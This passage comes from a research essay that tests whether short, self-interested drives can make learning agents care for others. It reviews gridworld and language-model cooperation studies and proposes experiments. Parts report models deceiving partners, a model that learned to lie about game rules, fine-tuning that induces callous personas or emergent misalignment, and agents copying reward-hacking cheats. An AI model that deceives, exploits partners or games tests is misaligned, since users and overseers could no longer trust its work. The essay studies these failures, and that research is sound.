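Cooperation can also break down when the group grows or metabolic load rises, so a result at one setting may not hold at the next one up. In Commons Harvest with seven players, benevolent agents with access to true rewards gathered 657 apples. With nine, their total was −2,268, a loss that only the beams can produce, and all but one of the other main learners with a social preference also collapsed. Sanyal's agent stopped helping at higher metabolic loads.

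Researchers would therefore learn more from training the same kind of agent at several sizes than from getting a better result at one size. Suppose that with one drive, small, medium and large agents help 50%, 70% and 80% of the time, and that with another they help 80%, 70% and 50% of the time. Researchers who studied only medium agents would find 70% for both, and would miss that helping increases with ability under the first drive and decreases under the second. They would have to keep the drive fixed and run the selfish and matched-w baselines again at each size, in a world where agents can help in several ways and can look away. They would also need more than one algorithm and more than one game, because Johanson and colleagues found that wider networks earned more with one learning algorithm but not with an older one, and larger networks made Leibo and colleagues' agents more aggressive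 in one game and more cooperative in another.

Even if a series of tests used agents with 2 million to 200 million adjustable values, the largest would still be 500,000 times smaller than the brain. Helping might increase with size throughout that range and still decrease in larger agents. If it decreased within the range, that would be enough to show that the small agents' kindness was a poor guide to how larger learners behave with the same drive.

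## Language models fine-tuned to cooperate

Using language models largely answers the objection about scale. The smallest open model in the experiments below has 1.7 billion adjustable parameters, compared with about 2 million in the Clean Up network, and even small chat models can discuss illness, debts and broken promises. But the problem of the training text returns, because these models have already been trained on an enormous amount of writing about what people value.

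### Moral rewards in simple games

*MoralReason* (2025) discusses work in which Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned language models with moral rewards in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models are usually given values by training on people's preferences between answers, which leaves the values implicit. Tennant and colleagues wrote the values down as formulas. A utilitarian reward depends on consequences, so with two players it is the sum of their points, or w = 1. A deontological reward depends on the action itself and might, for example, subtract points for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, whatever happens next. In both cases the designers supply the concern or the norm, so the first premise of the argument fails here as it did for homeostatic coupling.

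The models then applied what they had learned to other simple games. *MoralReason* objects that the training was long and the new games were similar to the old one, which makes it hard to prove that the models had learned anything general. A model that had only learned to pick the action with the largest total payoff would pass in any game with a payoff table, but that skill alone would not enable it to work out what to do for a sick neighbor.

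*Pedagogical Games* reports a more demanding test. The training games contained only numbers and no moral language, and the tests were interactive environments with unrelated content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only when the model trained on repeated public goods games and the difficulty of the environment suited its ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not carry over to the tests, so the prisoner's dilemma seems a poor way to teach general kindness.

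This is the best evidence here that a short reward can have wide effects. But a table of numbers doesn't show which actions in an unrelated environment would hurt somebody. The model must have learned that from text, so the new reward can only have made it act on that knowledge more often.

### Training for one's own points

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several families of open language models to maximize their own points in three two-player games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they renamed the actions A and B so that a model could not simply recall the famous game. All the models at first earned more than two constant defectors would, but then drifted towards defection. In two harder games about dividing goods, Qwen models did better than greedy players would for a while, then became greedy too. Llama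 and Gemma models did badly in those games from the start and became greedy without first showing much cooperation.

Trust-and-Split, one of the harder games, shows how much this lowers scores. Two players divide ten coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the better rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 point to the other, and each sees only their own hand. They exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests. Honest players who give all ten coins to whoever values them more earn 100 points per round between them, or 50 each on average. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

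Piche and colleagues measured these average rewards per round:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for own points | Same | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained for summed points | Same | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained for summed points | Trained for own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Same | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained for own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |

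Training for summed points applies team reward to a language model and gives the partner much more weight than this game requires. When a player who values the coins at 1 asks for all of them, that player gains 5 points and the partner loses 50. If both are honest about their hands, giving the coins away is therefore better whenever w, the weight on the partner's points, is above 0.1. The resulting agents did almost perfectly with one another and very badly with a greedy partner. That partner earned only 0.7 points more per round than two cooperators would each have earned, while the cooperator lost 32.4.

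Advantage Alignment is a learning rule meant to avoid this. An agent's *advantage* is how much better things turned out for it than in comparable games. The rule makes actions that benefit the partner more or less likely according to a changing weight:

weight on partner = β × recent total of the agent's own advantages

Here β is a constant, and older advantages count for less. The weight is positive when the agent has been doing well and negative when it has been doing badly. Like the weight in Byrnes's circuit, it can change from moment to moment and fall below zero. In one recording, an agent answers a greedy proposal with another, then goes back to sharing once its partner does. With β set to 0, every training run ended with the agents acting greedily.

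The rule that makes these agents look forgiving derives from a model of how a partner responds to its own payoffs, and it is meant to improve the agent's own results. This is therefore another case of cooperation without separate concern for the partner, like the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues. The rule is also not fully reliable. Agents still became greedy in two of eight runs, and when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

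They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximize its own points against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly. The smaller model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger one accepted this and asked for fewer coins. The larger model's size and cooperativeness did not protect it from a partner that had learned to exploit its trust and carelessness.

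### What the models do before the experiment

Selfish gridworld agents are a natural baseline because they start with no habits, whereas a language model always starts with some. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies without special training for the tournament. They were generous, rarely defected first and retaliated when provoked.

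Some of this cooperation depends on wording. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models chose "Cooperate" all or nearly all of the time, even when the payoffs or framing changed. When the researchers changed only the labels, from Cooperate and Defect to Circle and Square, all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two actions. Most people would also hesitate over unfamiliar labels, but they would probably still consider how each action affected the other player. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that cooperation also varied with the prompt's language and with the size of the payoffs, even when the proportions between them stayed the same.

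Models may learn kindness from human text and lose it in later training. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Coopshift*. They compared seven open models at three stages: after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and saw up to the last 40. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where each player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others, the pretrained models cooperated in about 54% of decisions. The models fine-tuned on examples cooperated in about 14%, and those from the last stage in about 10%.

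However, the pretrained models cooperated about 54% of the time whether a payment gave the others 2.4 times or 1.1 times what it cost. A model that ignored the payoffs and chose at random would do much the same. In another game, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everybody, the pretrained models volunteered 81% of the time when volunteering cost little and 70% when it cost a lot, so they did not always ignore the payoffs. Still, some of the apparent drop in kindness after fine-tuning may be because the models chose less randomly.

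More capable models are not reliably more cooperative either. Across six economic games, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less than ordinary ones and did less to enforce norms. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports similar free-riding in public goods games. These results don't support the hope that concern for others simply grows with ability, though the models tested were early reasoning models and later ones may differ.

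### Making self and other look alike

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) changed language models' internal activity rather than rewarding their choices. Neuroscientists had found that unusually altruistic people show more overlap between their brain responses to their own experiences and to other people's, so the researchers trained the models to have more overlap of this kind.

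In their main scenario, the model wants to steal an expensive object, and so does a burglar called Bob. One room contains the expensive object and the other a cheap one. Bob asks the model where the expensive object is, and the model counts as deceptive if it points him to the cheap one. The fine-tuning used pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether the model was recommending a room to itself or to Bob. At one layer of the network, Carauleanu and colleagues compared the activations for the two prompts and trained the model to reduce

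loss = average of (self activation − other activation)²

The models never received a reward for honest answers. Even so, deception fell sharply in all three:

| Model | Before | With a request to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

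The models lost little general ability. They could still nearly always identify where Bob thought an object was when he had seen it somewhere else, so they had not completely lost the distinction between themselves and Bob.

The test scenarios were very similar to the training ones, though the objects and rooms were new. When Carauleanu and colleagues changed the story to a treasure hunt, the two larger models completely stopped deceiving Bob, but the Mistral model still deceived him 99.7% of the time. The Mistral model's deception rate before training also differs between versions of the paper. It is 95.2% in the workshop version, also titled *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, and 73.6% here.

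Overlap also may not have caused the honesty. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticizes the method as driven mainly by intuition and dependent on finding the right representations of self and other. Gemma's deception, for example, fell by about 90 percentage points, but the overlap that Carauleanu and colleagues had planned to measure across its layers did not change. They found an increase only when they looked at a different part of each layer.

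A simpler explanation may be that training makes the model answer Bob's question as if it were recommending a room to itself. It would then name the room with the expensive object, which happens to be the honest answer. Suppose Bob wants the cheap toy for his daughter, but the model would choose the expensive watch for itself. A considerate model would send him to the toy, while one that treated his question as its own might send him to the watch. Testing both kinds of case would help distinguish concern for Bob from a habit of naming the valuable object.

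Carauleanu and colleagues also used the method on small networks with two layers of 64 units and no training on text. One agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal and had learned through rewards to lure the other agent to the wrong one. Overlap training significantly reduced the luring. Human text cannot explain this result, so it is more relevant to the compact generator hypothesis than the larger models' honesty is. But the designers chose which of the agent's representations to bring together, and the agent did not develop the overlap from a drive of its own.

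### Selecting kindness or generating it

A short signal can have a large effect by leading a learner to build a new disposition, as the compact generator hypothesis requires. It can also have a large effect by selecting one of many dispositions the learner already has, much as a short catalogue number is enough to find a long book.

Fine-tuning experiments can show that L(V | M), the description length of the values V when the pretrained model M is already available, is small. But the hypothesis is about L(V), the description length without M, and M was trained on a vast collection of writing by people who already had human values. If a model can imitate a million distinguishable characters, 20 bits are enough to pick out one of them, no matter how long it would take to describe that character from scratch.

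There is good evidence that language models already have a concept of empathy for fine-tuning to select. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports that simple classifiers trained to recognize empathy from a model's internal activations were almost perfectly accurate in three models, one of which had no safety training. Removing words associated with empathy from the texts did not change the accuracy. A model can represent empathy without acting on it, but fine-tuning then only has to connect the model's behavior to a concept it has already learned.

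The fine-tuning results therefore support a different claim, that a learner which already represents human values needs only a short pointer to them. This is close to Millidge's linguistic account of human values. It also resembles the way Byrnes and Cannell link innate signals to learned concepts, but their signals have to work in a child who has not read anything.

An engineer may be quite satisfied with a pointer, because there is no need to recreate childhood if a library will do.

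### Small signals for cruelty

If fine-tuning mostly selects dispositions, equally brief training should be able to select an unpleasant one. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They used questionnaires that measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends. They fine-tuned seven commercial and open models on answers typical of these traits, in some cases to as few as 36 questions, and trained other copies on the opposite answers.

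The models trained on the dark answers scored higher for all three traits on a questionnaire they had not seen, and lower for sharing other people's feelings. They also gave harsher answers to moral dilemmas. They endorsed harmful acts that were wrong on both utilitarian and duty-based grounds 44.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% before training. Training on the opposite answers lowered the trait scores.

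On a five-point scale, 36 answers carry at most 84 bits, while Byrnes guesses that the human reward function might take about a million. Once the questions are fixed, one bit is enough to set the direction, by specifying whether the answers agree or disagree with the callous statements. This doesn't show that callousness grows from 84 bits. Lulla and colleagues attribute the result to personas that the models had absorbed from human writing, and the same explanation could apply whenever a short signal makes a model kinder. Their tests used questions with short answers, so they show less about how such a model would treat somebody over a long conversation.

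Training that doesn't mention character can also have broader effects. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure computer code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before such training could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening certain internal features that had become less active in the misaligned models restored better behavior, without teaching the models why it was better. The last two results would be expected if the training had changed the balance among dispositions already present.

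Fine-tuning on a narrow task does not always change a model's behavior elsewhere. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It was more common in larger models and usually appeared after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping training earlier often prevented it. A study of moral rewards should therefore test for broad effects at several points in training, because a model might cooperate in the game long before its behavior changes elsewhere, or that behavior might change only because training continued too long.

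A shift towards kindness is therefore weak evidence about drives. If small signals can move a pretrained model's character in either direction, moral training is almost as likely to produce a kinder model when the compact generator hypothesis is false as when it is true.

### Controls for what the model has read

The most useful control would be to give the same reward to a model whose training text did not cover human social life. Researchers could pretrain it on computer code, mathematics and descriptions of nature, then fine-tune it on numerical games like those in *Pedagogical Games*, which require no moral vocabulary. If the model went on to help in unfamiliar situations, that would be strong evidence that the reward had produced this behavior. If it cooperated only in the training games, the wider kindness of ordinary models would probably come from their training text. Filtering the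 text would be difficult, because even arithmetic books describe children sharing apples. The model would also have to match an ordinary one in general ability, or it might fail because it could not understand the new situations.

An irrelevant or random reward is much easier to test. Further training can change a model whatever the reward favors. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on dialogues graded for deception, once to favor business interests and once to favor honesty. The share of its lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 77% after the business training and to 76% after the honesty training. If they had run only the business version, the rise would have looked like an effect of the incentive. The direction of training did affect how often the model lied in at least one comparison. Honesty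 training combined with a reward for outcomes lowered that rate from 51% to 40%, while none of the business versions clearly raised it.

Suppose training with a moral reward raises the rate at which a model helps strangers from 40% to 70%. If training with an irrelevant reward raises it to 60%, the moral content of the reward accounts for only about 10 of the 30 points.

A plain instruction to cooperate takes even less effort. If it works as well as the reward, the model could already cooperate and only needed to be told to. Gallego's program-writing models, for instance, produced cooperative strategies without further training. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) raised cooperation in a four-player stag hunt from 0% to 48.3% without such an instruction, by letting the agents exchange a single word. Their series of increasingly complex practice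 games, meant to teach cooperation, lowered payoffs in another game by 27.4%.

Instructions do not always work. Asking Carauleanu and colleagues' models to be honest had no effect, and Piche and colleagues' prompts for reciprocity worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the harder games. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that models often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their payoff, even when the prompt made the moral context explicit. Fine-tuning adds something in such cases, but it may only be a stronger way to bring out a disposition the model already had. The failure of an instruction therefore does not show that the reward created the disposition.

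The remaining control is to train the same model on an equally short signal for cruelty, using the same number of examples and the same tests. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a suitable method. The researchers calculated what a purely selfish player and a morally motivated one would choose in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and used each set of choices to fine-tune GPT-4o. Adding a player that gains from others' losses would require only a change of sign in the calculation. If kindness spread to new situations much more readily than cruelty, the asymmetry would be worth explaining. The model's earlier safety training might be the cause, so the comparison would have to include a model without it.

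### The same model in a group

Most of these studies test a model alone, with one partner, or with copies of itself. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that such tests may reveal little about how the model behaves in a group. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

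When the agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the team's submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models and the rule against cheating were the same.

Agents seem to take the acceptance of a cheat partly as permission to copy it. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the cheat, probably in part because it showed them a method that worked. Even when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents prevented cheating better, especially before a cheat had been accepted.

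The group's influence varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain the variation. Testing a single agent would not have revealed which models the group could influence.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and breaking a rule about software tests is very different from cruelty. But the same design would be easy to adapt to cooperation. Researchers could take a model that shares reliably after moral fine-tuning, place it in a group where one member takes everything and the record marks this as acceptable, and see whether it keeps sharing. They would also have to test whether any change persists, because Vaid's results on persistence are mixed. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents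 that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figure was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

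## Experiments that could tell the hypothesis from its rivals

Most experiments so far measure how well agents do, and few compare agents with people, so the fifth premise, that the behavior resembles human caring, is almost untested. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to fill this gap by giving agents a sense of guilt and using human data to set its strength.

The data came from 40 people in a brain scanner, who repeatedly chose between a certain sum of money and a 50/50 lottery. Sometimes they chose for themselves alone, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few rounds they rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad result lowered a participant's happiness when the participant had made the choice. The estimate, 1.118 points, became the guilt weight w. They then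 trained two agents to take turns choosing for both, with this reward for the one that chose:

reward = own payoff − w × partner's shortfall

The shortfall is the amount by which a risky choice left the partner below the lottery's average. A safe choice never causes one.

| | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| **w = 0 (selfish)** | 10.1% |
| **w = 0.5** | 15.0% |
| **w = 1** | 39.8% |
| **w = 1.118 (from human data)** | 45.9% |
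| **People choosing for themselves and a partner** | 48.4% |

The agents with the human weight came closest to people, but the comparison is with a single percentage, 48.4%, and the formula has one adjustable number. Safe choices became more common as w rose, so a weight that matched people was likely to be easy to find by trial and error. If the trend between the last two settings continues, that weight is about 1.17. A formula that left out the partner and gave every risky choice a fixed penalty could probably match the percentage too.

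The human data also barely constrain the weight. Its standard error is 7.39, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −13 to 16. That range includes all four weights in the table and weights at which an agent would enjoy its partner's losses. If responsibility had no effect on happiness, an estimate at least this large would occur 44% of the time. Mehta and Shah acknowledge the problem and treat the estimate as a starting assumption. They also trained each kind of agent only once, so the difference between 39.8% and 45.9% could be due to chance.

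The units don't match either. In the human data, 1.118 is measured in points on a happiness scale, but in the agents' reward it multiplies an amount of money. If people had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would have behaved almost like selfish ones.

The 48.4% figure also probably has little to do with guilt. In the original experiment, reported in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (Gädeke, Willems and colleagues, 2026), people in the scanner chose the lottery about as often for themselves alone as for themselves and a partner. (A separate group outside the scanner was slightly more cautious when a partner was involved.) The safe choices therefore seem to reflect ordinary caution with money, which the agents lack. The agents' guilt penalty applies only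 when they have a partner, so the model implies that they choose safely about 46% of the time with a partner and only about 10% without one. The people in the scanner showed no such difference.

In Gädeke and colleagues' analysis, a partner's bad result made participants less happy if they had chosen the lottery themselves (p = 0.0045). So responsibility changed their feelings without making their choices more cautious. A simple reward learner would have trouble reproducing this, because it learns to avoid any large penalty it can predict. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (2025) reports another pattern that would be good to test against, in which the harm done had more effect on guilt, while responsibility for it had more effect on shame. Matching several such patterns with one set of drives would be much better evidence than matching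 one percentage.

Mehta and Shah are right, though, to compare agents' choices with people's instead of ranking agents by their scores, because the selfish agents in their game earned the most.

### People and agents in the same game

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had 120 people play Clean Up in groups of five and trained agents to play the same game. In one condition, every player had a different color, and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own record. Human groups cleaned and harvested much more when they could tell players apart.

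The agents had this reward:

reward = apples − α × (cleaning below the group's average) − β × (cleaning above it)

Because α was about 15 times as large as β, an agent mainly disliked doing less work than the others. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a wish for a good reputation. The formula resembles the earlier one for inequity aversion, but it compares the agents' work instead of their apples.

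The agents also cleaned much less when they were anonymous, but the design made this almost inevitable, because the drive depends on knowing how much the others clean and the anonymous condition scrambled that information. The size of the effect also differed between the agents and the people. An earlier version of the study, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), gives F statistics for cleaning of 1,091 for the agents and 199 for the people. This statistic compares the difference between conditions with the remaining variation, so the agents responded far more uniformly.

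A second similarity is more interesting because no term in the reward directly encouraged it. Both people and agents took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, and they did so more when they could identify one another. However, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn in this game. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the apples soon thin out, so the others can learn when to go and clean. But five beginners moving at random will almost never each stay in a separate part of the river. If this explanation is right, learners with quite different drives might take turns too.

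They also argue that agents with inequity aversion, a social value orientation or a reward for influence would not become less cooperative when anonymous, because those drives do not depend on telling individuals apart. This prediction would be worth testing because, if it held, several existing drives would fail to reproduce a result found in humans.

The human results also make Clean Up a questionable test of caring. If people had cleaned mainly because they wanted the others to have apples, anonymity should have mattered less. It may have mattered partly because players could no longer see whose turn it was, but concern for reputation is at least as plausible a reason. An agent that played exactly like a person might therefore have reproduced a wish to look good, without caring about anyone's welfare.

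### Features that nobody trained for

A better test would look for features of human caring that don't help a group score. A designer who wants cooperation has no reason to build these in, so they are harder to produce by accident. Byrnes's account of social drives suggests four. The table gives a test for each:

| Test | Humanlike response | Team-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| A partner is in pain and nobody can help. The agent can give up some food to close a shutter. | Often closes it | Leaves it open, because the partner's loss counts whether or not the agent sees it |
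| A friend and a stranger are equally hungry, and there is food for one. | Feeds the friend | Feeds either |
| An old enemy, now poor and harmless, is in pain. The agent can end the pain at a small cost. | Often refuses, and may stay to watch | Helps, as it would help anyone |
| The agent can help at some cost, either in front of others or unseen. | Helps more in front of others, but also takes pride in helping unseen | Helps equally in both cases |

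Each test needs a control for simpler explanations. An agent might close the shutter because any movement distracts it, so it should also be tested with a busy scene in which nobody is suffering. *Social drives 1* lists subtler ways to escape sympathy, such as seeing the sufferer as unimportant or as a kind of automaton, but closing a shutter is much easier to measure.

An agent might feed a friend because friends repay favors. The friend should therefore be about to leave for good, and the agent should have seen enough departures to learn that nobody returns. The enemy has to be poor because an envious agent, such as those Hughes and colleagues trained in 2018, would harm anyone richer than itself. The enemy also has to be harmless because refusing to help a dangerous one could just be prudence.

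Pride before an imagined audience is the hardest to test, because an agent that helps when alone may only be repeating a habit that others used to praise. *Social drives 1* holds that a person can get a reward merely by thinking, as when someone realizes an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment. Byrnes also thinks that approval explains why people who relieve someone's suffering end up feeling better than normal, not just back to normal.

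An experiment could separate pride from habit by changing what the audience admires. Suppose an agent has learned to help by carrying food, and then sees an admired companion turn away in disgust when a third agent carries food. If the agent imagines the companion's reaction, it should carry less the next time it is alone, even though nobody has scolded it. A habit would take longer to change, and a team-reward agent would keep carrying the same amount because the food is still as useful.

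Whether a feature counts as evidence depends on the drives built into the agents. Partiality and spite would be unsurprising in agents with Byrnes's switch between friend and enemy, but much more informative in agents without it.

### Aintelope and Cannell's simulated worlds

In 2022, three volunteers from Hamburg took up Byrnes's call to work out how human social instincts operate, and started a project called aintelope. They wanted to show first that a fairly simple set of instincts can produce complex behavior in one agent and speed up its learning, and then that a few instincts can shape prosocial behavior in groups. Ideally, the agents would end up behaving as if they valued altruism or honesty. The volunteers had already collected more than 60 candidate instincts and built a first toy world.

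The project's first status report, *aintelope project update*, appeared in February 2024. It describes a simulated savanna, hackathons, code improvements, and experiments on learning speed and on agents with several instincts, but gives no result on prosocial behavior. The group worked entirely as volunteers until September 2023, when a grant began paying two members for six months, so the missing result mainly reflects how much work must come before such a test. One of them, Roland Pihlakas, later published the gridworlds with bodily needs described earlier, but their sharing task had a built-in reward for the other agent's meals.

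The long list of candidates also creates a statistical problem. There are about 5.5 million ways to choose five instincts from 60. Naming one of these sets takes only about 22 bits, so a successful set would still be compact. But researchers who tried thousands of sets would probably find some whose agents happened to cooperate in a toy world.

Cannell's far more ambitious proposal, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, is to raise AI agents in closed simulated worlds, or simboxes. The agents would grow up in humanlike bodies in a historical or fantasy setting, without access to modern human knowledge, and would believe they were people. Researchers could see how altruistic the agents became and how they behaved once they were powerful. Magic would replace technology, including equivalents of nuclear weapons, so agents could become dangerous without learning anything useful about the real world.

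Cannell thinks the difficult part is designing the agents' beliefs. If they expect a god to judge them after death, they have a selfish reason to be kind, and observers can't tell how altruistic they are. Most human cultures have developed a belief like this. Cannell therefore suggests worlds without divine judgment, or with gods who reward something unrelated to kindness. Aztec religion came close to the second kind, with a paradise for people killed by lightning or drowning.

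This precaution makes sense if the aim is to exclude fear of punishment. But if Byrnes is right, imagining an approving audience is part of how human caring works, and a god is one such audience. A simbox without any imagined judges might therefore lack some humanlike caring too. A better experiment would compare worlds with and without belief in such judges.

A simbox also would not test whether caring grows from self-interested drives alone, because Cannell would add a mechanism that gradually redirects the agents' drive for empowerment toward the empowerment of others. The simulation would still be valuable because it would show, as no gridworld can, whether this mechanism is sufficient to produce caring and remains stable in a capable agent with a rich social life.

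Byrnes objected, in an exchange with Cannell, that even a complete success might produce agents that care for one another but not for us. Their innate detectors might classify a human as one of their own, as an outsider or as something to which social feelings do not apply. Byrnes doubts that anyone could predict which, and points out that people love some animals and factory-farm others. Cannell replied that agents raised among realistic simulated humans would need a strangely specific detector to treat real humans differently, and that people readily see minds in animals and even in objects.

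I think Cannell's reply works for recognition, but recognizing that a creature has a mind is not the same as caring about it. Researchers could test this without real humans by raising agents among their own kind and then introducing a weaker creature with a different face, voice and way of moving.

### A better experiment

An experiment that took these problems into account could have eight steps:

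1. One team writes the drives and publishes the code before the main training begins. The list might contain hunger, warmth, pain, curiosity, pleasure in touch, and pleasure at a facial pattern that agents show when they are well fed. No drive may receive another agent's energy, pain or score, or label anyone a friend or an enemy. The team can adjust the drives' strengths in a separate practice world, but not afterwards.
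2. The team also writes down what the world must contain for a failure to count. It would need individuals that agents can recognize, real rivals, suffering that nobody can relieve, and ways to look away.
3. A second team, preferably of skeptics, writes the tests after it has seen the drives. It can then exclude any feature that a drive supplies directly. It keeps the tests secret until training is over.
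4. The researchers raise at least 20 separate groups from different random starting points. The agents go on learning throughout their lives, including during the tests.
5. They train the usual baselines in the same world and match the plain weight w on cooperation. If the experimental agents rescue 70% of injured neighbors, the researchers adjust w until the comparison agents do too. Differences in partiality or spite then can't simply come from one group being more helpful.
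6. They run the hidden tests. These should include a partner who is hungry but wears a mask with the well-fed expression. An agent that cares about the partner should offer food, while one that only likes the pattern should be content with the mask.
7. They raise new groups without the touch and face drives. For comparison, other groups grow up without a drive that has nothing to do with other agents, such as a liking for bright colors included for this purpose. In some adult agents, the researchers switch off the two social drives and let learning continue, to see how long any caring lasts.
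8. They repeat everything with networks of, say, 2 million, 20 million and 200 million adjustable values. At each size, some groups grow up with scripted elders who praise kindness to strangers, and others with elders who discourage it.

A skeptic could fairly object that pleasure at seeing a well-fed face is close to a reward for another's welfare. Some groups of agents should therefore grow up with touch as their only social drive, and others with no social drive at all. The groups with no social drive would test the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which all drives are self-interested.

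### Reading the results

The compact generator hypothesis would be best supported if most of the untrained features appeared with the social drives and not in the baselines, disappeared when the drives were missing, and grew stronger in larger networks. Suppose each of the four features has a 70% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false, independently of the others. The chance of three or more appearing is then 65% if the hypothesis is true and 3% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 24. The chance of one or none appearing is 8% if it is true and 82% if it is false, so that result would reduce the odds of the hypothesis by a factor of about 10. However, the features may not be independent. If partiality and spite always appear together, they should count as one.

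If agents with a plain w showed the same features, the features would probably come from the world or the learning algorithm rather than from the particular drives on the list. If kindness to strangers depended on what the elders taught, whatever the agents' drives, that would support Millidge's view that people learn most of their values from one another. If the elders' teaching made no difference, that would count against his view.

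Yudkowsky's view suggests instead that the researchers would have to add another drive for each missing feature. They could test this by plotting the number of features against the length of the drives' code. If one added drive brought three new features, the list of drives could stay short, but if ten features took ten more drives, the list would start to look like Yudkowsky's "thousand shards" of desire.

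A supporter could respond to a failure by arguing that the agents' world was too simple. That reply is good if the plain-w agents also failed to learn to help, or if the world lacked something on the list that the first team published. A supporter could also argue that the agents were too small. That is reasonable if the features became more common as agents got larger, but hard to defend if they became rarer.

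After any failure, the supporter could also say that the list of drives was wrong, and Byrnes expects most lists to be wrong. One failure would refute only the published list, but fifty would make the claim that some short list works look much less likely. Each new list would need new hidden tests, since its designers would have learned from the old ones.

A supporter could also reply that human caring took many generations to develop. Researchers could then let young agents learn from older ones for as many generations as the supporter likes, but not from human books, because that would bring back the problem with language models.

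Finally, an engineer might not want an agent to have all four features. Most people would prefer to live with an agent that helped friends and strangers alike and took no pleasure in anyone's pain, even though it would fail half the tests.
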